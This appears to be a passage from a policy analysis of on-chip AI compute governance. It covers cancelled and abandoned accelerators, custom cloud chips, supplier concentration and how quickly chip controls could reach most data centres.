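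Dojo, Tesla's supercomputer for training its driving software, ran on chips that Tesla designed. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025. TTNews reported that Elon Musk, the chief executive, said it made no sense to divide the company's resources between two quite different chip designs. He also called the second version of Dojo an evolutionary dead end, according to the Chinese-language outlet TechNews. Reuters reported that about 20 staff had recently left for a new company, DensityAI, and that Tesla was moving the rest to other computing projects. In its accounts for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla (2025) recorded $238 million of charges for supercomputer assets, cancelled contracts and departing employees. It attributed them to the "convergence of AI chip design efforts", which almost certainly refers to the end of Dojo.

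Five months later, in January 2026, Musk announced that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3, now intended for computing in space, according to TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown*. Tesla said on a later earnings call that it had only "begun to discuss ideas" for the chip, according to a transcript from Equibles. By November 2026 Tesla was planning a different kind of chip. Earlier Dojo designs relied on fast memory within the chip, while the new one will combine several smaller pieces of silicon with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*. A control written for the first Dojo would therefore probably not run on the third.

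In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla acquired an unnamed AI hardware company for $1.95 billion in stock. Electrek's *Tesla quietly closes its secret ~$2 billion AI hardware deal* reports that investors have speculated the company is DensityAI, which would mean Tesla also bought back some of its former staff, but Tesla has not confirmed this. All but $222 million of the price depends on staff staying or on the technology being deployed, and Tesla rated the performance milestones "improbable".

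The other cancelled chip, AI4.5, was for cars. 刘 (2026) gives the timeline in *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消* (roughly, "Tesla's AI4.5 chip reportedly cancelled less than eight months after its disclosure"). On 22 April 2026 Musk announced the chip as an upgrade to Tesla's current AI4, with 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 16 and production in mid-2027. On 22 November he said that high memory prices had forced a cut to 24 gigabytes. By 3 December Tesla had reportedly cancelled the project because the chip could not move data to and from its memory fast enough. The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* cites two people familiar with the matter as the source of the report. Tesla's Chinese office did not respond to 刘's questions.

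Tesla's cars will stay on AI4 while the company studies whether it can adapt AI5 or AI6, which it designed mainly for robots and data centres, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) (roughly, "Tesla said to cancel AI4.5 car chip over memory bandwidth"). Cancelling AI4.5 therefore leaves an older chip in use for longer. Similarly, if a regulator were waiting for a new accelerator with better security circuits and the maker cancelled it, data centre operators would keep installing the old model without them.

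### Graphcore, Groq and Rubin Ultra

Graphcore, founded in Bristol in 2016, sold an accelerator called the IPU that kept much more memory on the chip than a GPU does. It reached a valuation of about $2.8 billion in 2020, but for 2022 it reported revenue of only $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million. In 2023 it stopped selling in China, citing US export rules. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought the company in July 2024. Neither side disclosed the price, but press reports estimated it at around $600 million, less than investors had put in. Graphcore kept its name and its Bristol headquarters as a SoftBank subsidiary, so IPU customers could still contact their supplier.

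The position of Groq's customers is less clear. The US company makes inference chips and rents out access to them. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff would join Nvidia. CNBC reported that the deal was worth $20 billion. Groq remains an independent company with a new chief executive, and said its cloud service would continue. Nvidia did not formally buy Groq and has no obvious duty to support the chips Groq had already deployed, but the people who knew those chips best now work for Nvidia.

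In March 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, with four large pieces of silicon in one package. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report in June 2026 that Nvidia had dropped that version over worries about manufacturing it. This is weaker evidence than a company statement. If the report is right, customers will still buy Nvidia accelerators in 2027, but in a different package. A control that ran on Nvidia's usual security processor might need little change, while one built around the four-part package would need a new design.

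### Which exits leave chips behind

A cancelled design matters to a regulator mainly if someone is still using the chip. Companies cancelled four of these designs before selling any chips, and at most a few samples exist outside their laboratories. In the other cases, working chips still existed after the maker or its plans changed.

| What happened | Cases | Chips still in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
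| Maker cancelled the design before general sale | Nervana NNP-T (2020), Falcon Shores (2025), four-part Rubin Ultra (reported 2026), Tesla AI4.5 (reported 2026) | None, apart from test samples |
| Maker sold or used the chip, then dropped it | Nervana NNP-I (2020), Dojo (2025) | NNP-Is with a few committed customers; any Dojo machines that Tesla kept running |
| Another company took over the maker or its key staff | Graphcore (2024), Groq (2025) | IPUs that Graphcore had sold; Groq's chips in its own and partners' data centres |

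Dojo is an imperfect fit for its row because Tesla built the machines for its own use and did not sell them. This also would have made oversight easier. Tesla designed the hardware, wrote the firmware and owned the machines, so an inspector would have had to deal with only one company. Oversight is harder when chips are sold to buyers who have no other connection to the maker.

A chip can remain supported after its maker is acquired. SoftBank could pay Graphcore to maintain the IPU for ten years, or it could move every engineer to a new product next month. The regulator would need to know which, and a press release about the sale is unlikely to include that information.

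### When the maker stops supporting a chip

No government has yet required the controls described earlier, so their effects after a chip maker closes can only be inferred from how each control works. Suppose a start-up closes in January after selling 5,000 accelerators that answer location checks, count their own operations and need a new licence every three months.

The location check would fail first on the start-up's side. Each chip still has its private key and can sign a landmark's random number. But if the start-up ran the landmarks and held the list of public keys, nobody could now check the signature. Officials would no longer know where the chips were, though the chips would keep computing at full speed.

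The firmware would stay at its last version. A small advantage is that its correct fingerprints would never change, so a verifier could keep using a saved copy. However, if a researcher later found a flaw, it would remain unpatched on all 5,000 chips. A flaw that exposed private keys would defeat the location check, and one in the meter would let owners report any total they liked. Someone would also need to keep revoking the certificates of stolen keys, as Nvidia does for its own chips.

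The rules built into the firmware would stop being updated, so the chips might keep reporting training runs that the law no longer covered. Even a regulator with the right to update the chips might find the old hardware too weak for the new software. Tesla has had this problem with AI3, the computer it introduced for its cars in 2019. Seven years later, Tesla still updates AI3, but with a reduced version of its software, because AI3 has an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth.

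The licences would cause the most trouble. If the start-up issued them, the last ones would expire by April, and the chips would then stop or slow sharply. Owners who had broken no rule would lose the use of equipment they had paid for, perhaps in the middle of a job for a hospital or a bank. Officials would face heavy pressure to waive the licence requirement.

But an official cannot waive the licence requirement by announcement, because the chip responds only to a valid signature. Whoever has the private key would have to sign a final licence large enough to cover the chip's remaining use. For a chip running at two billion clock cycles a second, five more years would take about 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> cycles. Nobody could revoke that licence if the owner sold the chips to a smuggler a month later. Issuing one-year licences would keep some control, but someone would have to stay in business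 to issue them. If the start-up had lost the key, or a liquidator had wiped the server that held it, no waiver would be possible.

A sealed guarantee processor has the same problems and some physical ones. Its battery would eventually need replacing, and a false alarm could disable an accelerator when nobody was left to repair it. A fixed group of linked chips would keep working until one failed, but the owner would then need someone with authority to admit a replacement. Power meters, billing records and inspectors' visits would still work, because none of them relies on the chip's maker.

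A regulator has to decide in advance whether a chip stops or keeps running once its maker no longer supports it. Stopping is the safer default against smugglers, but it is worse for everyone else. A sensible compromise might be to renew licences only for owners whose chips an inspector has recently seen, but this works only if someone other than the maker can sign the licences.

### Who could take over

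Three remedies seem possible. They are inferences from the way the controls work, and no regulator has tried them on accelerators.

The first is escrow. Before selling its first chip, the maker would give a third party its firmware source code, build tools, list of public keys and update-signing key. The third party would release them if the maker closed. Most of this is cheap, and the public keys are not secret. The signing key is the dangerous part, but splitting it among several holders, as FlexHEG's designers suggest for rule changes, would reduce the risk of theft.

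Escrow does not keep the engineers available, though. When Tesla ended Dojo, part of the team had already left for another company and the rest were moving to new jobs. A regulator who received the source code for a discontinued accelerator might need months to find people able to fix a flaw in it safely. Escrow is therefore a good way to keep checking signatures, but it works poorly for getting patches.

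A law could require anyone who buys an accelerator company to keep issuing security updates for, say, five years, since the people who can write patches usually go with the business. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers some precedent. From December 2027, it will require makers of products with digital components to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. SoftBank could have met a duty like this for Graphcore, and Intel did something similar voluntarily for the NNP-I.

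Requiring buyers to support old chips has the drawback of making struggling companies harder to rescue. If supporting an old chip costs $10 million a year, a five-year duty costs the buyer $50 million. That is about a twelfth of Graphcore's reported price, but it could be more than a smaller start-up is worth. The buyer might then wait for a bankruptcy and hire the engineers, leaving no successor to take on the duty. A law that applied only to acquisitions would also not cover the Groq deal. To cover it, the law would have to require a company, before it licenses out its technology and lets its senior staff go, to show that it can still maintain its chips.

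The third option is for a public body to issue the licences and run the landmarks from the start. A regulator already signs the licences in Petrie's simple firmware scheme, so licensing would continue if a chipmaker closed. IAPS's estimate suggests that running the landmarks would be cheap. But a public issuer could not fix firmware, and a government would gain the direct power to switch off customers' chips. Foreign buyers who already distrust American controls would dislike this most. A public body seems the obvious choice for location checks, which cannot stop a chip.

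These remedies work better together than separately. A public body could hold the public keys and run the location checks from the first sale. The successor could supply patches, with the escrowed code as a fallback if there was no successor. These measures may be unnecessary for a very small number of chips, because a government could buy them all. If the 5,000 accelerators in the example sold second-hand for $5,000 each, buying them would cost $25 million, half as much as five years of patches.

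### How much capacity is at stake

The abandoned accelerators did very little of the world's AI computing, which is the strongest reason not to worry about their abandonment. Graphcore's revenue in 2022 was $2.7 million, less than 0.02% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $15 billion in its financial year to January 2023. Intel's sales target for Gaudi, which it missed, was $500 million, or 0.4% of Nvidia's data-centre sales for roughly the same year. Intel charged less for its chips, so its share of computing capacity would have been somewhat larger than its share of sales, but still tiny.

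Tesla sold no Dojo hardware, but Musk forecast in 2024 that Dojo would provide computing power equivalent to about 8,000 H100s by the end of that year. Tesla's main training cluster at the time had about 50,000 H100s. Nobody outside Tesla knows how much of the forecast capacity it installed.

Judging by these numbers, losing every one of these products would probably have changed coverage by well under one percentage point. Even 100,000 abandoned accelerators would be only about 0.5% of the world's frontier chips. The frequent cancellations are therefore a poor argument against hardware-based oversight in general. They show that chip start-ups are risky, but not that a control on Nvidia's accelerators would soon stop working.

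A small share can still matter if one owner has all of it. For example, 8,000 H100-equivalents, each running at 40% of a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would together reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 36 days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about a year and one of 10<sup>27</sup> about ten years, so the chips would be nearly useless for frontier training. Their owner would also have to keep thousands of ageing chips working together without help from the maker. Most people trying to avoid a control would find it easier to use older Nvidia GPUs, which are plentiful and have good software.

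Those older GPUs will probably cause the bigger problem with unsupported chips. Nvidia's CUDA 13 software, released in August 2025, dropped support for the V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, although older versions of CUDA still run on it. Nvidia still supports the H100, but Fleet Intelligence's attestation already excludes it. When a company as large as Nvidia retires a model, it could leave far more chips without a working control than the number of Graphcore, Dojo and Gaudi chips ever used. The remedies for abandoned chips would therefore be more useful if they applied whenever a maker ended support for a model, even if the maker was doing well.

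## Custom chips at cloud firms and new chip makers

The accelerators that failed did very little of the world's AI computing, but the chips that cloud firms design for themselves do a lot. If Google, Amazon and others keep replacing Nvidia's GPUs with their own chips, a control built only into Nvidia's chips will cover a smaller share of computing capacity each year, even while Nvidia's sales grow. Supporters of hardware controls reply that the new chips still come from the same few factories, and both sides are partly right.

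### How cloud firms became chip designers

Google has run TPUs in its data centres since 2015. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the chip's overall architecture, and its partner Broadcom works out the physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Google didn't have to find customers for the early versions because it had plenty of its own work for them. Its engineers also wrote the software, so it didn't have to persuade outside programmers to give up Nvidia's. TPUs are also cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU, while Nvidia gets $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell GPU of similar speed.

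Amazon entered chip design in 2015 by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company. Its early AI chips were only about 30% as powerful as the later Trainium2, which came out in late 2024. By February 2026 Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and all of them were in demand. Anthropic was the main user and needed far more of them than Amazon did. Each chip costs Amazon roughly $4,000 and is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, which sells for more than $20,000.

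Microsoft's first chip, Maia 100, was reportedly better suited to image processing than to generative AI and never ran Microsoft's AI services at scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Maia 200 was about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes and staff left. Microsoft began using it to run OpenAI's models in January 2026, and the chip is gaining ground, according to Martin's *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (2026).

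Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips to run models for Facebook and Instagram, and in March 2026 it announced four new generations to be deployed by the end of 2027. Meta still relies on Nvidia to train its most advanced models. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Jalapeño, a chip for inference only. OpenAI designed it around its own language models, Broadcom turned the design into silicon, and Celestica, a manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). Broadcom was shipping the chip by September, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

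A guaranteed buyer clearly helps, and Intel never had one for its accelerators. But it isn't enough, because Microsoft had plenty of AI work that Maia 100 could have done, and Tesla had its own driving software to train on Dojo. The TPU and Trainium2 also suited jobs that were needed at enormous scale. Google could rewrite its own software to fit the TPU, and Anthropic was buying so much capacity that rewriting software for Trainium2 was worthwhile. Both chips also had experienced design partners, though so did some of the less successful chips.

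### How much capacity each company supplies

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about 65% of all the accelerator capacity sold by the end of 2025 and Google for about 18%. These are estimates because most companies do not publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by estimated prices. For Google, it estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue came from TPUs and divides that by the price of a TPU. For Amazon, it mostly uses the company's own figure for Trainium2. It then converts every chip to H100-equivalents using the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so a seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

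These estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI had estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips before Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. For Google's TPUs, it gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or 16% to 22% of a world total of about 20 million. Comparisons based on peak speed also leave out how much of that speed a chip sustains in use. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that TPUs sustain about 90% of their peak on common AI models and GPUs 70–80%, which would make Google's real share somewhat larger.

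Nvidia's share has probably fallen since 2022, but by less than a chart of the same data suggests. The chart puts Nvidia at 100% in 2022 because Epoch AI tracks TPUs only from 2023 and Amazon's chips only from 2024, although Google was already on its fourth generation of TPUs in 2022. By the fourth quarter of 2025, the decline had slowed or stopped. Nvidia supplied 65.5% of that quarter's new capacity, according to the data graphics site Voronoi, almost the same as its share of all capacity sold up to then.

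Other sources give Nvidia a much bigger share. 财联社, a Chinese financial news service, puts it at about 90% of the accelerator market in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026; roughly, "Nvidia's moat under siege"). Peddie's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* gives one company 95%. Figures like these usually measure revenue, and Nvidia charges far more for the same capacity. A $37,000 Blackwell GPU provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents, at roughly $15,000 each, while a $12,000 TPU works out at about $5,200 per H100-equivalent. If Nvidia supplied 65 units of capacity at the first price and Google 18 at the second, Nvidia would receive 91% of their combined revenue. A regulator who used revenue to estimate coverage would therefore greatly overestimate how much computing a control on Nvidia's chips reached.

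*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity, about 2 million H100-equivalents, was twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. But the whole market is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by Josh You. Total shipments were about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so at that rate they should have reached about 9 million nine months later. Broadcom's 2 million would be 22% of that, the same as Google's share in the last quarter of 2025.

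Google's share of all installed capacity is probably rising slowly from 18% towards 22%, but it isn't about to overtake Nvidia's. Company forecasts also point to a slow shift. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in its 2027 financial year, and Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75%. If both are right, Broadcom's AI revenue will rise by only about 14% relative to Nvidia's.

Going by the same shipment figures, a mandate should cover other chip makers as well as Nvidia. A control on Nvidia's chips alone would have covered 65.5% of the capacity that the five tracked makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Adding the other three American makers, Google, AMD and Amazon, would have raised this to 97%, with Huawei making up the rest. Nvidia is losing share, but so far mostly to firms that the same government can regulate.

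### Who owns the capacity

The five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and TPUs made up more than three-quarters of Google's capacity.

Epoch AI's figures leave out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which are far less numerous than Google's and Amazon's. The 2025 figures also count every TPU as Google's, even one in somebody else's building, and every Trainium as Amazon's. Epoch AI plans to revisit this method now that outsiders are buying TPUs.

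The company that owns a chip is also not always the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud firms. Together with xAI, they probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A rule for chip owners would cover the cloud firms, but the training runs that most worry governments may belong to their customers. Because owners and users can differ, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched a separate set of estimates in September.

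### Custom chips go on sale

For years, the only way to use a TPU was to rent one from Google. This began to change in 2025, when Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs and started selling complete systems to outside customers. Three reports in October 2026 showed how far the change had gone.

Oracle (2026) announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs in its own cloud. It will be the first hyperscaler other than Google to do so. The service is due to start in 2027 and grow over several years, and Oracle will supply the power and cooling (Sugue, 2026, *Oracle to offer Google TPUs on OCI Cloud from 2027*). The companies have not disclosed the price or capacity (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027*), so outsiders cannot yet say how much this will shift the ownership figures.

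*Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to adapt its leading models to TPUs for both training and inference. The terms are unknown, and OpenAI is still one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger and better documented. Its stock-market filing lists $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and another $114.5 billion for Google's cloud services, though it doesn't break out the TPU share of the latter. Anthropic also expects it could spend $125–150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. By Parekh's count, the total is at least $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's computing commitments.

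A single chip design can now reach users in at least three ways. Google may own the TPU and rent it out, Oracle may buy it and rent it out, or a developer may lease a whole system through Broadcom. By 2027, a law that exempted "custom" chips because their makers keep them would also exempt many that their makers don't keep. It would be safer to define a covered chip by its performance, as the existing export categories do, and to apply the duties regardless of who holds it.

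The number of large chip owners will probably grow too. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming hyperscalers (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan sells them chips, so he has a reason to talk up their prospects. But even if both became large owners, a regulator would have to deal with seven big companies instead of five.

TPUs may be harder to smuggle than GPUs. Google designs them to work in groups of up to 9,216, joined by special links. In Oracle's data centres, the TPUs will keep those links and use Oracle's own network cards only to connect to the rest of the data centre, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026; roughly, "Oracle Cloud brings in Google TPUs and connects with ChatGPT"). A smuggler who stole a few dozen TPUs would lack the special switches and Google's support, whereas eight Nvidia GPUs in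 an ordinary server are useful almost anywhere. This difference could shrink if Google sold smaller systems to more customers.

### About 150 companies and very few chips

Around 150 companies are developing more than 200 AI chip designs, according to Jon Peddie Research figures cited by Cailian Press (财联社). The research firm elsewhere counts 108 AI processor companies and expects only 25 to survive until 2030. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of the field. Hardly any of these companies ship many chips, so the market is less scattered, and probably easier to oversee, than either count suggests.

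FuriosaAI, a South Korean firm whose customers include LG, is one of the more successful new chip makers. It planned to make 20,000 of its RNGD cards in 2026. Even if each card matched an H100, a generous assumption for a 180-watt card, the year's output would equal 1% of the TPU capacity that Broadcom shipped in one quarter. D-Matrix, a Californian start-up, said in June that it was increasing production for hyperscalers and AI labs, but gave no number that allows a comparison.

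Cerebras's capacity is harder to estimate. The company went public in 2026 and sells to Oracle, among others. Its processors are each the size of a whole silicon wafer, so a count of its chips would greatly understate its capacity, which it does not publish in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI leaves Cerebras out of its estimates and believes the makers it includes supply the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing. If that is right, Cerebras could double its sales without changing coverage much.

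A mandate could therefore exempt small makers with little loss of coverage. Suppose it exempted any company that sold fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents a year. At recent growth rates, the world will have bought roughly 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Even 100 exempt companies, each selling right up to the limit, would account for only 3% of that. The exemption would also partly answer the complaint that mandates favour Nvidia, since a start-up could sell its first chips before it had to build a full security system.

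The exemption would also need to limit how many exempt chips each buyer can acquire. Otherwise one customer could buy 10,000 units from each of ten exempt makers. This is more of a problem for inference than for a large training run, which would require getting ten unrelated kinds of chip to work together.

### The suppliers they share

TSMC makes the custom chips of all five companies described above. It accounts for about 90% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing, according to Epoch AI. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* confirms that the newest of these chips is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced.

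The packaging step is an even better place to find accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, because phones and ordinary computers use the same factories, but more than 90% of both high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging (the earlier estimate for CoWoS was 80–85%). An official watching the logic lines would have to pick accelerators out from millions of phone chips, whereas nearly everything that goes through CoWoS is an AI chip.

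The business of helping other companies design AI chips is also concentrated. Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of it, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom works with Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Marvell has worked with Amazon and Microsoft. In 2026 Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD together had about 86% of CoWoS supply. A rule requiring these three companies to report their orders would therefore cover most new accelerators, including some that their designers have not announced.

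Chip orders can reveal a company's plans before it announces them. In August 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis noticed a huge increase in TPU orders for 2026 and told its clients that Google would sell systems to outside customers. Google and Anthropic confirmed their TPU deal in October. A memory maker may learn of plans even earlier. Anthropic has said little about plans for its own chip, but someone has already approached SK Hynix about memory for it, according to Cailian Press (财联社).

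No law yet gives these suppliers duties of this kind. The table sets out what each could plausibly do, judging by its present role.

| Company | Duties that a law could place on it | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packager (mainly TSMC) | Report how many chips it makes of each design; refuse designs that are not on a register; check that an approved security circuit is in the layout | Control the firmware, or follow a chip after delivery |
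| Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | Report who buys high-bandwidth memory and how much | Tell what the finished chip does |
| Design partners (Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek) | Add an approved security circuit; record each chip's public key; report the first delivery address | Decide how the designer's firmware uses the circuit |
| Chip designer (such as Google or Amazon) | Write and sign firmware; run the attestation service; fix flaws; build meters and licence checks | Provide an independent check on itself |

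Memory would be a good way to check a designer's declared chip count. A seventh-generation TPU has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so 800,000 of them need about 154 million gigabytes. If the designer declared only 600,000, the declared chips would account for 115 million. Spares and failed packages might explain a gap of a few per cent, but not the missing 39 million gigabytes, which is a quarter of the total.

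Oversight through suppliers works best for counting and registering chips. The suppliers could also make sure that every accelerator left the factory with a key and a security circuit. But the circuit needs firmware to do anything useful, and only the designer can write and update that firmware. A foundry could refuse to make a chip without a meter, but it couldn't stop Google from later issuing an update that made the meter undercount.

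Some chips also avoid parts of this supply chain. Cerebras keeps its fast memory on the wafer and needs no high-bandwidth memory, so a record of high-bandwidth memory sales would miss its chips. Tesla has signed a $16.5 billion manufacturing deal with Samsung for its AI6 chip, and Huawei uses Chinese factories. Google has brought in MediaTek of Taiwan as a second design partner, although it also extended its agreement with Broadcom to 2031, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). These exceptions are small for now. The concentration argument is strong for the next few years, but it depends on TSMC keeping its lead, and a government that relied on the argument would have to keep checking that lead.

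### When one company makes, owns and uses the chip

When a neocloud buys GPUs from Nvidia and rents them to a developer, at least three companies have records that an investigator can compare. Nvidia knows what it sold, the neocloud knows who is paying, and the developer knows what it is running. But when Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs in its own buildings, it holds most of the useful records itself, because there is no outside sale or cloud bill.

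Export rules may not apply to these chips. The Chip Security Act covers exports and transfers abroad, so it would not apply to a TPU that goes from Taiwan to a Google data centre in Oregon and stays there. If Google sent the chip to its own site in another country, the Act might well apply, but Google would be both the exporter and the customer it was supposed to check. Epoch AI does not yet estimate which country chips are in, so it is unknown how much of this capacity is in the United States and how much is abroad.

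This matters less for stopping smuggling, since Google has little reason to smuggle its own chips to China, but it matters a great deal for domestic rules on large training runs. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, uses slightly under half of Google's capacity, or about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of that, running at 40% of a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, would reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 hours, and 10<sup>26</sup> in 12 days. A company with that much hardware could do a regulated training run on a small part of it, and outsiders would probably not notice.

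Attestation is also much weaker here. A signed report from an Nvidia chip in somebody else's data centre shows a regulator that the owner hasn't replaced Nvidia's firmware. A similar report from a TPU in Google's data centre would show that the chip was running firmware Google had approved. That wouldn't help a regulator who suspects Google, because Google could have approved firmware with a faulty meter.

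Governments could reduce this problem by bringing in a second party. Broadcom or TSMC could give each chip another key, certified by a public body instead of the designer. Firmware updates could require two signatures, one from the designer and one from an auditor who had read the code. Both would be a serious burden on a company that updates its software often, and the auditor would see very valuable secrets. Power readings and the memory records described above are cruder, but they need much less cooperation from the company.

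Concentrated ownership also leaves inspectors with fewer companies to cover. Agreements with five hyperscalers would give them access to 71% of the world's capacity, mostly in very large buildings that are hard to hide. These companies have a lot to lose if they are caught lying to a regulator, and thousands of employees who might report it, whereas a shell company with 2,000 smuggled GPUs has no reputation to protect. I expect a hyperscaler with its own chips to be one of the easier cases for location checks and chip counts.

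Selling custom chips to other companies could make self-policing less of a problem. Once Oracle owns TPUs that Google designed, it will have its own records of where they are and who rents them, and a commercial reason to check whether Google's firmware does what Google claims. The chips will be harder to track as they spread to more owners, but for a rule that depends on accurate metering, the second set of records is probably worth that added difficulty.

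## Whether controls can spread before the hardware changes

Even if every maker agreed to add a control, it would take years to reach most data centres. How quickly it spreads depends mostly on how fast the world's computing capacity grows and how many of the new chips carry the control. Developing on-chip controls and spreading them widely could take up to eight years, while Nvidia releases new accelerators roughly every year and OpenAI reportedly developed one in nine months. A control would not necessarily arrive after the hardware it was meant for has gone, because these periods measure different things.

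### What the timescales measure

| Process | Length | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Developing on-chip controls | 18 months to 4 years | Work by a leading chip firm, up to a finished control |
| Deploying them widely | About 4 more years | From the finished control until enough chips in use have it |
| Chip Security Act | 1 year for basic checks, up to about 4 for stronger ones | From the bill becoming law to a requirement on exports |
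| Nvidia's releases | About 1 year | The gap between one model and the next |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | 9 months | Development of a single chip |
| Chip lifetime | 3 to 6 years | From installation to retirement |

Ansari cites CNAS (2024) for the development and deployment estimates. If Nvidia had started work when CNAS published them in January 2024, it would have finished between mid-2025 and the start of 2028. But Ansari found no working prototype in April 2026, so most of the development time probably lies ahead.

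Chip design may have become faster since then. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reported the nine-month cycle but noted that the companies had disclosed few details. It is unclear whether the nine months include OpenAI's early planning, or whether they end with a finished design or a working chip. Broadcom also had years of experience with Google's TPUs. An existing security circuit could probably go into a new chip on a similar schedule, but inventing one and letting outside experts attack it would take longer. Eighteen months therefore seems plausible for a control made from familiar parts, and four years for something like a sealed guarantee processor.

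Nvidia releases chips every year, but it takes more than a year to design each one and works on several at once. In March 2025, it announced Rubin Ultra for release in 2027. A regulator who wanted new circuits in a 2029 chip might have to settle the specification by 2027. Some releases are also updates to an existing design. The H200, released between the H100 and the B200, was mainly an H100 with more memory. The major generations came about two years apart, since Epoch AI dates the first shipments of the A100 to June 2020, the H100 to late 2022 and the B200 to late 2024. Frequent releases also help a regulator, because a control that misses one generation can go into the next.

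Epoch AI's range for chip lifetimes is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the exact figures controversial and says many chips from 2023 or earlier are likely still in service. A cloud company may retire a chip because a newer one does more work for the same electricity, while someone with cheap power could keep using it.

The Chip Security Act's deadlines have lengthened. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. A July draft, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended this to a year. The draft also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, which makes it easier to comply without altering the chip. Rehman suspects industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The association's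 public statement came eight months after the July draft, though its members could have lobbied privately before then.

A year should be enough for the basic requirement, because on-site inspections would satisfy it and need no new technology. Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The version of the bill that Rehman quotes gives the department two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, they might not be compulsory until December 2030. The department could also decide not to require them, because the 2025 text's "shall" require suitable mechanisms became "may" in the later one. CNAS's longest estimate for developing the mechanisms is also four years, so this deadline would put little pressure on chip makers to work faster.

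### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents when a control becomes required on new chips, and none of the existing chips has it. A year later, capacity has grown 2.5-fold to 125 million. If all 75 million of the new H100-equivalents have the control, it covers 60% of total capacity.

More generally, suppose capacity multiplies by g each year and a share c of new capacity carries the control. After t years, the old chips make up 1/g<sup>t</sup> of the total, and the rest is new. Ignoring retirements, this gives:

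coverage = c × (1 − 1/g<sup>t</sup>)

The table shows the result for several values of g and c.

| Yearly growth (g) | Share of new capacity with the control (c) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 100% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 3.3 | 65% | 45% | 59% | 63% |
| 2.5 | 65% | 39% | 55% | 61% |

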